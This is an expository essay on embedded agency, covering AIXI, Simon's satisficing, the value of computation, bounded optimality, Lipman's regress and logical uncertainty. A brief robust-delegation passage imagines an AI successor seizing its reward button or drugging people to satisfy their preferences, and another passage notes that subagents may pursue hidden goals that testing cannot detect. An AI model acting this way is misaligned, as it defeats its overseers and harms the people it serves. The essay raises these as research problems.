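# Bounded Rationality, Formal Epistemology and Decision Theory as Partial Work on Embedded Agency

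## What would a theory of embedded agency have to explain?

An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it models and acts on. People and robots are embedded agents. Such an agent is smaller than its world, other things in that world can predict or copy it, and it can think about and change itself. Most formal theories of rational choice instead describe a dualistic agent, which stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. Nobody has a general theory of embedded agents. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant gave the problem its current form in *Embedded Agency* (2019), which they wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose agent foundations research programme seeks a mathematical theory of embedded agents.

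Researchers were studying parts of the problem long before it was called embedded agency. Since the 1950s economists have studied people who choose with limited time and memory. Philosophers have studied people who do not know where or when they are, and people whose choices somebody has already predicted. Logicians have studied systems that reason about their own proofs. Whether all of this counts as work on embedded agency depends on what a theory of embedded agency would have to explain. The easiest way to see that is to look at what the existing theory leaves unexplained.

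### The standard picture of rational choice

In the standard picture an agent has a set of possible actions, a list of ways the world might be, a probability for each of them, and a number (a utility) for how well each action would turn out in each case. The expected utility of an action is the probability-weighted sum of its utilities,

$$EU(a)=\sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s),$$

and a rational agent takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a courier can take the motorway, which needs 20 minutes when clear and 60 when jammed, or a back road that always needs 35. She puts the chance of a jam at 0.3 and cares only about speed, so each minute counts as −1. The motorway scores −(0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60) = −32 and the back road −35. She takes the motorway.

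Bayesian updating is the rule for handling news. The new probability of a hypothesis h, given evidence e, is

$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}.$$

Suppose the courier's traffic app sends a warning on 80 per cent of jammed days and 10 per cent of clear ones. When a warning arrives, the probability of a jam rises from 0.3 to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or about 0.77. The motorway now scores about −51, which is lower than the back road's score.

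None of this is hard, partly because the set-up assumes away the main difficulties. The courier starts with a list of possibilities that contains the true one. She is also logically omniscient, which means she knows every consequence of what she believes and is never unsure how a calculation will turn out. Finally, she is outside the system she is thinking about. The jam does not depend on how she reasons, her list of possibilities does not include her own mind, and the outcome is a function of an action she supplies from outside the system.

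The assumption that the truth is on the list is called realizability, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that Bayesian learning keeps some of its guarantees without it. If a hypothesis h starts with probability π(h), the agent's overall forecast always gives the evidence at least π(h) times the probability that h gives it. The agent's logarithmic score can therefore never fall more than log(1/π(h)) behind that of h. If h starts at one in eight, the agent falls behind by at most three bits, however long the run. But this guarantee only covers prediction relative to the hypotheses on the list. When none of them is true, the agent's beliefs can swing back and forth forever, and its estimates of hidden causes can be badly wrong.

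### AIXI, an agent outside its world

The purest dualistic agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a mathematical definition of ideal intelligence. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, pictures agent and environment as two computing machines joined by two tapes. On one tape the agent writes its actions, and on the other the environment writes back an observation and a reward. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot read. At step k, AIXI takes the action

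$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that might be the environment, and U is a universal computer that runs q on the agent's actions. The sum includes only programs that return exactly the observations o and rewards r in question, so AIXI learns by discarding programs that disagree with its history. A program of length ℓ(q) has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so ten extra bits cut its weight by a factor of about a thousand. The alternating maxima and sums repeat the courier's calculation up to the last step m. At each step, AIXI chooses the action with the best average result over what might come back, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step.

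None of AIXI's hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. Every hypothesis it considers is a program, and a program describing such a world would have to produce AIXI's actions. No program can do so, because none can evaluate AIXI's formula exactly. The formula sums over all programs, and no general method can tell which of them will ever finish. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter co-authored, lists this among the theory's shortcomings and adds that AIXI cannot consider a second AIXI in its surroundings for the same reason.

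Making AIXI computable does not answer Demski and Garrabrant's objection to it. Hutter's bounded version, AIXI*tl*, is computable and, by his measure, does at least as well as any agent with program length l and time t per step that can prove how well it performs. To do so, it needs time of the order of t × 2^l, far more than the agents it is compared with. Demski and Garrabrant are happy with theories that nobody can run. They object that AIXI explains rationality using an agent much bigger than the world it has to learn about, which leaves out what they want to understand.

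Hutter saw some of the difficulty himself. In a passage on robots he describes one that works perfectly until its battery is nearly flat and then stops for good, before it has had time to learn about recharging. His remedy is to build in some reflexes beforehand. That is sensible engineering, but it comes from outside the theory: in the formula a flat battery can appear only as a run of zero rewards, and the agent goes on choosing regardless. (The word "embedded" can mislead here. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, calls AIXI an agent "embedded" in an unknown environment, by which he means only that it interacts with one.)

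### Four features of an embedded agent

Demski and Garrabrant explain the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives in the real world, and her situation differs from his in four ways.

Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels. For Alexei, the game is a function from button presses to pictures, so he can compare what different buttons would do. Emmy's action is a fact about the world that contains her. She will take only one action, and it is unclear what she compares it with.

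Emmy is smaller than her environment. A complete model of the world would include a complete model of Emmy, and that alone would fill her head. A reader of the LessWrong edition of *Embedded Agency* objected that fractals contain exact miniatures of themselves, so a part can in principle mirror the whole. Another reader replied that exact miniatures require infinitely many points, while a computer has finite memory. This reply seems right for any agent one could build.

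An embedded agent can reason about itself and improve itself, so a theory would have to explain how it can tell an improvement from a change that damages its goals. The agent is also made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so the world can damage or rearrange it, and its parts can work against each other.

The features overlap. Emmy can improve herself because she has parts to rearrange. Because the world is much larger than she is, it can contain copies of her, and copies make it unclear where her own output ends.

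### Four problems that follow

From these features Demski and Garrabrant derive four subproblems, which they regard as aspects of a single one.

"Embedded Agency" uses the term "decision theory" for the question of how an agent can compare actions when it is part of what it is reasoning about. Its central example is an apparently trivial choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. The agent knows its own program. It searches for proofs of what it would get for each choice, takes the five if it finds a proof that the five pays more, and otherwise takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the five. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's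 own proof system can prove this. Löb's theorem says that whenever a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can prove P. So, given enough time, the agent finds a proof of P and takes the five.

A LessWrong reader objected that no real agent could be certain of its own program. Demski and Garrabrant reply that a little doubt does not make the agent's comparison of its options sensible. An agent may think that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had scrambled its circuits, conclude that turning right is correlated with disaster, and always turn left for that reason alone. The same heading covers Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already predicted the agent's choice.

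Embedded world-models are models that fit inside an agent and are still useful to it. Building one is difficult partly because of size and partly because the model belongs to the world it describes. If road builders will see a map of the road they are building and intend to prove it wrong, no map can be accurate, however much paper is available. Demski and Garrabrant also include ontological crises under this heading, in which an agent discovers that the world does not contain the things its goals refer to. These crises do not depend on embeddedness, since, as another LessWrong reader noted, a dualistic agent could have one too.

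Robust delegation concerns an agent that makes a more capable successor and wants it to serve the original goals. Suppose people build such a successor and reward it by pressing a button whenever they like what it does. It would get more reward by seizing the button than by working out what they want. If it instead scores its plans by its best estimate of human preferences, it no longer has that reason to seize the button. But it could then satisfy people's preferences very easily by giving them a drug that made them want nothing except the drug. The problem also arises without a second agent. An embedded agent's future self is part of its environment, so staying true to its goals while it learns is also a kind of delegation.

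Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from pursuing goals of their own. A house-building agent might delegate the stairs to a subprocess whose only goal is to build stairs. Such a part can also arise by accident when an agent searches a large space of programs for one that performs well. Similarly, natural selection favored reproduction but produced humans, who want many other things. Testing has limited power to detect this problem. Suppose the only requirement is that a program print 1 and never 0. Some programs of length L will print 1 for a very long time before their first 0, and the longest such delay grows with L faster than any computable function. In the worst case, no feasible amount of testing can show that a program will keep meeting the requirement if nobody understands its code.

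### A yardstick for partial work

Attempts to model the agent as part of its world tend to capture some of the four features and lose others. In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring let the environment compute the agent. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises their framework: at each step the environment may produce a new agent program and new hardware to run it on, so there is no separate channel for observations. This captures much of embeddedness, but the framework defines the best agent as the one someone would choose if they knew how likely the environment is to turn one agent into another, and Orseau and Ring concede that "we greatly lack insight" into those probabilities. This chooser, as Demski and Garrabrant object, thinks about reality from outside, so the framework still has a dualism, now between the designer and the world.

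Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, treat the agent as a pattern inside a computation such as Conway's Game of Life, an unbounded grid of cells that change colour according to their neighbours. Their agent occupies finitely many cells, so it is always smaller than its world and made of the same material. They then assume fixed channels, with everything that affects the agent's interior arriving through a set input region, and prove that the agent is then equivalent to an ordinary agent exchanging observations and actions with an environment.

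Genewein and colleagues credit a third attempt, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), with fixing AIXI's inability to model itself. The paper describes agents that hold beliefs about whole universes, themselves included, and that predict their own next action along with their next observation. This is real progress on self-reference, but it is narrower than the word "embedded" suggests, because the agents still draw their actions and observations from fixed sets and rely on an oracle, a source of answers that no ordinary program could compute. The paper also explicitly leaves out the case in which the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy.

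Work can keep a feature of the problem without being aimed at the problem. Martin Löb published his theorem in 1955 to answer a question that the logician Leon Henkin had asked about formal systems. The theorem determines what the agent does with the two bills, so it overlaps with the theory of embedded agency, but Löb was not aiming at that theory. Work is aimed at the problem when the researchers chose their question because of it and regard the features they dropped as still to be addressed. Meulemans and colleagues meet that standard. Overlapping work can be just as useful, or more so, but it gives researchers no particular reason to go on to the next feature.

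For any line of work, then, it is worth asking which of these features its model of the agent keeps, and which it assumes away:

- **No fixed channels.** Can the world predict, copy or alter the agent by routes other than a set list of inputs and outputs?
- **Smaller than the world.** Does the agent have to manage with less memory and computation than a full model of its surroundings would take?
- **Reasoning about and improving itself.** Can the agent form beliefs about its own reasoning, and change it?
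- **Made of ordinary parts.** Can the agent's parts break, or work against one another?

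## How should an agent choose when thinking is costly?

A real courier delays the parcel while she works out which road is faster, whereas the courier in the standard picture compares her routes instantly and without effort. Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1950s. Their theories start from the fact that an embedded agent is smaller than its world.

### Stopping at good enough

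Economists in the 1950s usually assumed that a decision maker knew every option and could calculate which was best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon set out to replace this decision maker with one who has only the knowledge and computing capacity of an actual organism. He later named the project bounded rationality. Simon's agent considers an outcome satisfactory if it reaches a threshold, called the aspiration level. It examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches this level. Simon called this satisficing in a 1956 companion paper on the environments in which such simple rules work.

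Satisficing is a rule for when to stop searching. In Simon's example, someone selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and accepts the first offer of at least that much, without having to rank offers she has not seen. This rule can greatly reduce the amount of searching. In the middle of a chess game, there are about 10^24 possible sequences for the next sixteen moves, eight by each side. Simon tried his method on two such positions, looking for a good move instead of the best one, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

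The outcome depends heavily on the aspiration level. Simon suggested that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so that the search eventually ends. In an appendix he also worked out the ideal level for the house seller. She should accept an offer today if it beats what she can expect from waiting and choosing well later. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and she must sell by the third day. On day three she must take whatever is offered, which averages $15,000. She should therefore refuse $12,000 on day two, which raises her expected price if she waits until then to $16,000. So on day one she should accept only $18,000.

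The calculation requires the probability of every offer on every remaining day, and Simon argued that sellers seldom know these probabilities. A seller who doesn't know them sets a high minimum price at first, watches the offers and adjusts the minimum. Simon thought people find this kind of rationality good enough and are able to practice it.

### What is a further thought worth?

Satisficing leaves open whether a little more thought would have been worthwhile. In a 1967 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the statistician Leonard Savage described someone betting on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory assumes logical omniscience, so she would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether a theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected that the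 attempt would lead to paradox.

Another statistician, I. J. Good, proposed in 1971 to put the cost into the calculation. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, quote his definition of "type II" rationality: "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." On this view a computation is like a purchase. Its value is the improvement it can be expected to make to the choice, less what it costs:

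$$VOC(c)=\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_a EU(a\mid r)\Big]-\max_a EU(a)-\text{cost}(c).$$

Here c is a computation and r is its result, which the agent does not yet know. The first term is the average value of the best action once the agent knows r. The second is the value of the action that looks best now.

Suppose the courier has the roadworks timetable in her bag. The timetable and the date together determine whether the motorway will jam, but she has not worked this out and puts the chance at 0.3. If she leaves now, she takes the motorway and expects a 32-minute trip. If she works it out first, she will take the motorway on clear days and the back road on jammed ones, and her trip will average 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 35 = 24.5 minutes. The computation therefore shortens the trip by 7.5 minutes on average. If it takes two minutes, its net value is 5.5 minutes. If it takes ten, its net value is −2.5 minutes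 and she should leave without doing it. A logically omniscient courier would gain nothing from the computation because she would already know the result.

The obvious policy is to keep thinking while some computation has positive value, then act. *Learning to select computations* (2017) treats this as a decision problem in which the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are computations. To solve it exactly, the agent must value each computation by taking into account all the computations that might follow. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), this is intractable, as Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who founded the approach, recognised. Programs therefore usually look only one computation ahead. For instance, the planning method in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) evaluates each step of thought as if it were the last.

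That shortcut can fail. Suppose the timetable has two pages. After reading the first, the courier would put the chance of a jam at either 0.25 or 0.35, and from the second she would then learn whether there is one. She prefers the back road only if the chance is above 0.375, so the first page cannot change her choice by itself. An agent that looks one step ahead counts only the time it takes to read that page and drives off without reading it, although the two pages together would save 7.5 minutes.

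Designers of AI agents still use this kind of accounting. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, applies it to reasoning, tool use, evidence gathering and verification.

### Deciding how to decide

Deciding whether to think also takes thought. Before the courier spends a minute estimating whether the timetable is worth reading, she could ask whether the estimate is worth a minute, then whether that question is worth asking, and so on without end. Economists recognized this regress as an objection to the whole approach. If people choose actions imperfectly because calculation is hard, it is unclear why a theory should assume that they choose their methods of calculation perfectly.

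*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) gave the most thorough answer. In its example, an agent can take either $100 or an amount f(1). The agent knows the rule for f but not the amount. The rule might make f(1) zero if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. Lipman represents this ignorance by a set S₀ of states that the agent thinks possible, some of which may be logically impossible. He models computation as ruling out some of these states. Lipman (1999) uses impossible states again in a decision theory without logical omniscience.

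Lipman then builds up the agent's options in levels:

1. D₀ contains the two actions, taking the $100 and taking f(1).
2. D₁ adds every procedure that computes something about S₀ before acting, such as testing whether the number is prime. The agent may not know how long the test will take, so Lipman adds further states, S₁, to cover that.
3. D₂ adds procedures that investigate those new questions too, such as consulting a book of algorithms before choosing a test. These raise new questions in turn, and the construction continues through every finite level.

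In general, the finite levels together do not include every option. For example, an agent could follow a procedure that runs a computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on without end, but no finite level contains this procedure. Lipman therefore uses a transfinite regress, which treats the whole collection of finite levels as a new level, ω, that comes after them, and continues to ω+1, ω+2 and beyond.

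He proves that it reaches a fixed point. Let D(S) be the set of all procedures for investigating the uncertainties in S. At some level α,

$$D_\alpha=D(S_\alpha),$$

so that another round adds nothing. The proof depends on size. There is a ceiling on how many different courses a single procedure can take, and Lipman also limits how many levels one computation can draw on. Some infinite levels are so high that no collection of lower levels within these limits can climb all the way up to them. At such a height, every procedure must already have appeared further down. Without any limit on computations the construction would never close, because there would be at least as many procedures as sets of states, and the options would always outrun the states meant to describe them.

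At the fixed point, the list contains every option, including every way of investigating the options, and the states cover all the agent's uncertainty about them. Lipman then assumes that the agent takes the option that seems best to him. He calls this choice "optimal" only in that sense, since the agent may be badly mistaken about his options. The economist, not the agent, works through the levels to describe the agent's situation completely. Even in the complete description, no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that procedure.

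This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the theorem guarantees only that a suitable description exists. It doesn't show how to construct one, and it takes the agent's perceptions as given. Lipman acknowledges both limits. He also points out that an agent who misses some implications of what they know might choose differently if somebody merely reordered the rows of a payoff table, so a full theory would have to explain where the agent's perceptions come from.

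The higher infinities may be unnecessary for physical machines. Lipman shows that the ordinary sequence of finite levels is enough if each computation has finitely many possible results and uses a bounded, finite number of levels, and procedures stop within a fixed number of steps. A computer with finite memory and a deadline plausibly meets these conditions.

### Rational methods and irrational acts

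Some philosophers think the infinite hierarchy was a mistake. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) argues that it has little to do with the problems bounded agents face, since each new level takes more effort to think about and soon brings less benefit. His reply to the regress comes from a different puzzle.

Someone looking for a conference hotel decides to book the first room that costs under $150, lies within five miles, has three stars and includes breakfast. This is a sensible way to choose, but it may lead her to reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and then book a barely acceptable one for nearly $150. She would probably change her mind if she saw the two side by side, so a rational method appears to have produced an irrational act. The economist Frank Knight accepted this in 1921, writing that it is rational to be irrational when deliberation is more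 trouble than it is worth.

Simon counted behaviour as rational whenever it results from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad objects that this standard is too permissive. Told that a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many intelligent people say that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. In experiments, people take longer over such questions and report less confidence than they do over similar ones with no tempting wrong answer, so they seem to sense the risk. When researchers change the numbers, the mistake tends to disappear. Thorstad concludes that people supervise their own thinking reasonably well, since checking every quick answer would take too much effort. But it would be odd to call the belief that the ball costs 10 cents rational for that reason.

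He proposes judging each level separately. Booking a room is rational if no other booking has higher expected utility. Satisficing is rational if no other method of choosing has higher expected utility, once the effort it takes is included. Philosophers similarly distinguish a criterion of rightness, which is a standard for which acts are rational whatever process produced them, from a decision procedure, which an agent follows to choose. The hotel guest can therefore have a good procedure and make a bad booking without contradiction.

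The regress then becomes a series of separate problems, such as how to act, how to deliberate and how to supervise deliberation, and no single solution has to cover them all. An agent faces only the problems in which it has real options, which for people are probably the first few. If someone could deliberate at the twelfth level, the rational choice there would most likely be to do nothing.

This seems right as an account of which standards apply, but it gives an agent no method for deciding when to stop thinking. It also leaves Savage's bettor with a problem. If the expected utility of her bet has to reflect everything that follows from what she knows, then betting on the wrong digit is irrational, even if her decision not to compute the digit was sensible. Level separation can excuse her method, but it gives her a standard for the bet itself that she cannot use.

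### From acts to programs

In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian changed what the theory optimises. Good's type II rationality, as they read it, looks for the best deliberation for each separate decision, and finding that can be harder than the decision itself. They argue that designers control neither acts nor deliberations directly. Designers control programs, and programs generate both. So Russell and Subramanian define an agent with machine M as bounded-optimal if it runs the program

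$$l_{\mathrm{opt}}=\operatorname*{argmax}_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E}),$$

$$V(l,M,\mathbf{E})=\sum_{E\in\mathbf{E}}p(E)\,U\big(\text{effects}(\text{Agent}(l,M),E)\big).$$

The set L_M contains every program that machine M can run, and **E** is a class of environments E, each with probability p(E). Agent(l, M) is how the machine behaves when it runs program l. This behaviour consists of what the machine does at each moment, given what it has observed, and includes doing nothing while it is still computing. The effects are the history this behaviour produces in E, and U scores that history.

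No chess program can play perfectly under tournament conditions, because always finding the theoretically best move may take 10^50 times longer than the clock allows. But a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of different programs, 2^(2^26), so at least one of them has the best expected results. A machine can by definition run its best program, even though it may be unable to work out the perfectly rational act.

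The definition also stops the regress. Any thinking about thinking happens inside the program and uses the machine's time while the world keeps changing, so a program that spends too long on it gets a lower score.

In an example from the paper, a machine has three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the machine then gives the best answer it has. Running only the slowest procedure scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on average, because it has a 30% chance of finishing in time. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one scores 0.25, which no other program beats. On a machine twice as fast, that program would score 0.375 and the slowest procedure alone would score 0.455. The best program therefore depends on the hardware as well as the task.

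Russell and Subramanian tested the idea on a simulated mail sorter. Letters arrive at random intervals, and the machine must read each address before the next letter arrives or reject the letter. Slower procedures read more accurately. They compared the best single procedure with the best sequence of procedures, which produces a rough reading quickly and then improves it. At about six letters a minute, the rate at which both did best, the sequence did about 7 per cent better with no extra computing power. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less regular.

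These are simple machines, and the authors expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for larger ones, so they offered a looser standard. A program is good enough if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. One way to meet this standard is to run, in turn, the programs that are best for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 units. In the three-procedure example, this combination, run on a machine four times as fast, does at least as well as the optimal program whenever the deadline comes.

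### Are human shortcuts optimal?

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned this engineering idea into a method for studying people, called resource-rational analysis. The researcher specifies the problem a mind has to solve, the operations available to it and how much time or computation each one takes, then derives the best way to use those operations and compares it with what people do. *Resource Rationality* (Icard 2023) describes the approach as combining decision theory with the theory of computation. Researchers have applied it to eye movements in reading, to vision and to anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to the number a person starts from.

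A simple calculation shows how such an analysis can make a crude habit look reasonable. Suppose someone predicts which of two outcomes will happen by imagining cases, and each outcome appears in an imagined case with its true probability. If the probability of the first outcome is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a person who knew it would predict correctly 75 per cent of the time. Imagining a single case gives 67 per cent, and imagining three and following the majority gives 70. Tripling the effort adds only about three percentage points, so one case may well be enough if thinking takes any appreciable time.

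The method's weakness is that the researcher chooses which operations the agent can perform and how much time or effort each one takes. Almost any behaviour is optimal under some set of these assumptions, so an analysis explains little unless the assumptions have support beyond the behaviour itself. For example, the bat-and-ball findings fit the idea that people ration their checking sensibly, but they do not measure how much effort checking takes, so they cannot show that people check the right amount.

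The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defends shortcuts on other grounds. On his account of ecological rationality, a rule is rational if it suits the environment in which people use it, and a simple rule can beat a complicated one even when thinking takes no time or effort. Suppose the shops in a chain sell an average of 100 units a month each. The shops' long-run averages vary around this figure with a standard deviation of 5, and each shop's monthly sales vary around its own average with a standard deviation of 10. A manager who uses last month's sales as the estimate of a shop's long-run average has a mean squared error of 100. One who ignores the shop's sales and always guesses 100 units has a mean squared error of only 25, because a shop's sales vary more from month to month than the long-run averages vary between shops.

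Bayesians can reply that free information can never hurt and that every apparent exception involves a hidden cost of learning, a view Wheeler describes as Bayesian lore in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*. In the example, a manager who knows all these figures would give last month's sales one fifth of the weight and the chain's average the rest, which cuts the error to 20. The simple rule therefore does better than a bad use of the information but worse than the best use. Gigerenzer's case is strongest where people don't know the right weights and would have to estimate them from scanty data.

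Other economists model shortcuts without asking whether they are optimal. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, Rubinstein (2018) describes a model of bounded rationality as one that spells out how people reason, and considers it closer to a story than to a forecast. In one of his models, voters follow a simple rule instead of optimising. Each voter asks two acquaintances how they will vote. If the two name different candidates, she votes for whichever of those two she prefers, and otherwise she votes for her favourite. With 40 per cent of voters on the left, 40 on the right and 20 in the centre, the vote settles at about 39 per cent for the centre candidate and 30.5 for each of the others, so the centre candidate wins despite being the first choice of the fewest voters.

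### Who does the optimising?

All of these theories assume a small agent. Simon also came close to another feature of embedded agency, that the agent is made of ordinary parts. He wrote that what economists call the environment "may lie, in part, within the skin of the biological organism", because an agent has to take its speed and computing capacity as given, as it does the weather. But he set aside the question of how an agent might increase its capacities, so his account leaves out self-improvement.

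Theories of the value of computation let an agent reason about its own thinking, but they usually assume, as *Learning to select computations* does, that computations change the agent's beliefs and have no effect outside it. An embedded agent's thinking is a physical process that others can watch or interrupt. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* relaxes the assumption because a software tool may return information and operate the interface in the same call.

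Of these approaches, bounded optimality goes furthest towards describing an embedded agent, but its formula scores a program l only through Agent(l, M), the behaviour it produces. Two programs that behave alike get the same score in every environment, and swapping one program for another doesn't change the environments. The formula therefore leaves out predictors who read the agent's code and would have read different code if the designer had installed it, as well as accidents that corrupt the program while it runs. Icard also starts from a dualistic diagram, in which the agent is separate from its environment.

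In Russell and Subramanian's theory, the designer, rather than the agent, supplies the score, knows how likely each environment is and searches the space of programs. Checking 2^(2^26) programs one by one would take a far larger computer than the one that will run the chosen program. The learning algorithm in their paper also works outside the agent. They list agents that contain their own learning component as an open problem, and expect that a small one would have to keep rewriting itself as it became obsolete.

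The best reply on behalf of bounded optimality is that choosing among programs already treats the agent as a physical machine. The program takes up memory and runs at a certain speed, and the agent does worse if it is slow. The score depends only on behaviour, but this is easy to change. One can let the environment read the machine's memory, copy the program or flip one of its bits, and score the whole history that follows from installing program l. The instruction to pick the program with the highest score still makes sense.

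This reply largely answers the objections about fixed channels and unbreakable parts. But it does not help an agent that must find a better program for itself using only the machine it already runs on and its uncertain beliefs about how the world would respond to the change.

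## Can an agent hold rational beliefs without knowing all of logic?

An agent looking for a better program has to guess what each candidate will do before running it. The ordinary laws of probability don't allow such guesses, because they require certainty about every logical truth and require a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from MIRI, illustrates the problem with a distant digit of π. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. The axioms of arithmetic determine whether φ is true, so an agent that is certain of the axioms must give φ probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Most people who have not done the calculation would say 10 per cent, which violates the laws of probability whatever the digit is.

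The best-known argument for these laws has the same consequence. An agent whose probabilities break the laws is vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it considers fair but that together guarantee it a loss. Suppose an agent will buy or sell a $1 bet on φ for 10 cents. A bookmaker who has computed the digit buys the bet if the digit is a 7, sells it if not, and profits either way. Only an agent that already knows the digit is safe. An embedded agent cannot know every such fact, because it is smaller than its world and will always have calculations it has not done.

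### Relaxing the laws

According to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, if we describe what somebody believes as a list of ways the world might be, then either the person knows everything that follows from what they know, or some of the worlds on the list are contradictory. In 1975 he defended the second option and called the contradictory worlds "impossible possible worlds". An agent that has not computed the digit can then consider ten worlds, one for each value, and give each a probability of 10 per cent, even though nine of them are impossible.

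An agent who doesn't know all of logic can be modeled by including logically impossible worlds among the possibilities she considers, but it is hard to say which ones to allow. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, imagines someone who understands multiplication but has not noticed that an amount defined as 200 × 1 comes to 200. Describing her beliefs requires a world where multiplication works as usual but 200 × 1 is not 200. If every impossible world is allowed, the theory no longer rules out any belief.

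Ian Hacking relaxed the requirement on the agent instead of admitting impossible worlds. His *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) appeared in the same journal issue as Savage's remarks about betting on π. On Hacking's view, an agent must respect a logical relation only once it knows of it. Someone who has not computed the digit may give φ a probability of 10 per cent, and a bookmaker who has computed it can take their money without showing that they are irrational. Hacking therefore gives up the requirement that a rational agent be safe from every sure loss. Before the calculation, his rule permits 99 per cent as well as 10, and Garrabrant and colleagues object that it gives no way to choose between them.

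In the 1980s philosophers of science came to the same difficulty from another direction. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. When Einstein showed that general relativity implies the shift, physicists took this as strong support for his theory. But they were already certain of the shift. If T is the theory and E is the evidence, and P(E) = 1, then

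$$P(T\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid T)\,P(T)}{P(E)}=P(T),$$

so E cannot support T at all. This is the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980.

Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), answered that Einstein did learn something new when he found that T implies E. Garber lets the agent be unsure of this implication and update on learning it, as it would on other evidence. Suppose a physicist gives the theory a probability of 0.2. She thinks the probability that it implies the shift is 0.6 if the theory is true and 0.1 if it is false. When she sees the derivation, her probability for the theory rises to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08), or 0.6. Similarly, an agent could be 10 per cent sure that the axioms of arithmetic imply φ.

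Garber gives up omniscience only in part, since his agent still knows every logical truth that a truth table can check. The rise in the physicist's confidence also depends on her choice of 0.6 and 0.1, which the laws of probability don't require. If she had chosen the same figure twice, the derivation would not have changed her confidence in the theory. Philosophers still dispute the approach. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that two later versions, which let a theory explain the evidence without strictly implying it, are unsound or poorly motivated. Colin Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no approach of this type can work and that ordinary Bayesianism already has a solution.

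In 2004 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed limiting the sentences an agent considers. The agent's probabilities must obey the usual laws, but only as far as it can trace logical connections using sentences from its limited stock. The calculation that settles φ passes through many sentences outside the stock, so the agent may give φ a probability of 10 per cent. But the agent no longer has one set of probabilities for everything. If it considers more sentences, it may find a chain of reasoning that makes its old probabilities inconsistent.

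### Reading beliefs from choices

Lipman approaches the problem as an economist, starting from what people choose. He returns to the choice between $100 and an amount that is either nothing or $200, depending on a calculation the person has not done. If the person takes the $100 when the other option is worth $200, Lipman concludes that they think the other option might be worth nothing. He then adds an impossible world in which it is worth nothing.

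Lipman uses a person's choices to decide which contradictions to admit. Suppose two pieces of information are logically equivalent, but the person chooses differently depending on which one they hear. Lipman then adds a world where one is true and the other false. He adds no world to separate statements that the person treats as equivalent. The person's choices can then maximise expected utility over the enlarged list of worlds.

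The construction works only if the person's reasoning is orderly. Say that information I tells someone at least as much as I′ if hearing I′ as well as I would make no difference to them. Lipman proves that a suitable list of worlds exists exactly when two conditions hold:

- If I tells them at least as much as I′, and I′ at least as much as I″, then I tells them at least as much as I″.
- I tells them at least as much as a collection of statements exactly when it tells them at least as much as each statement in the collection.

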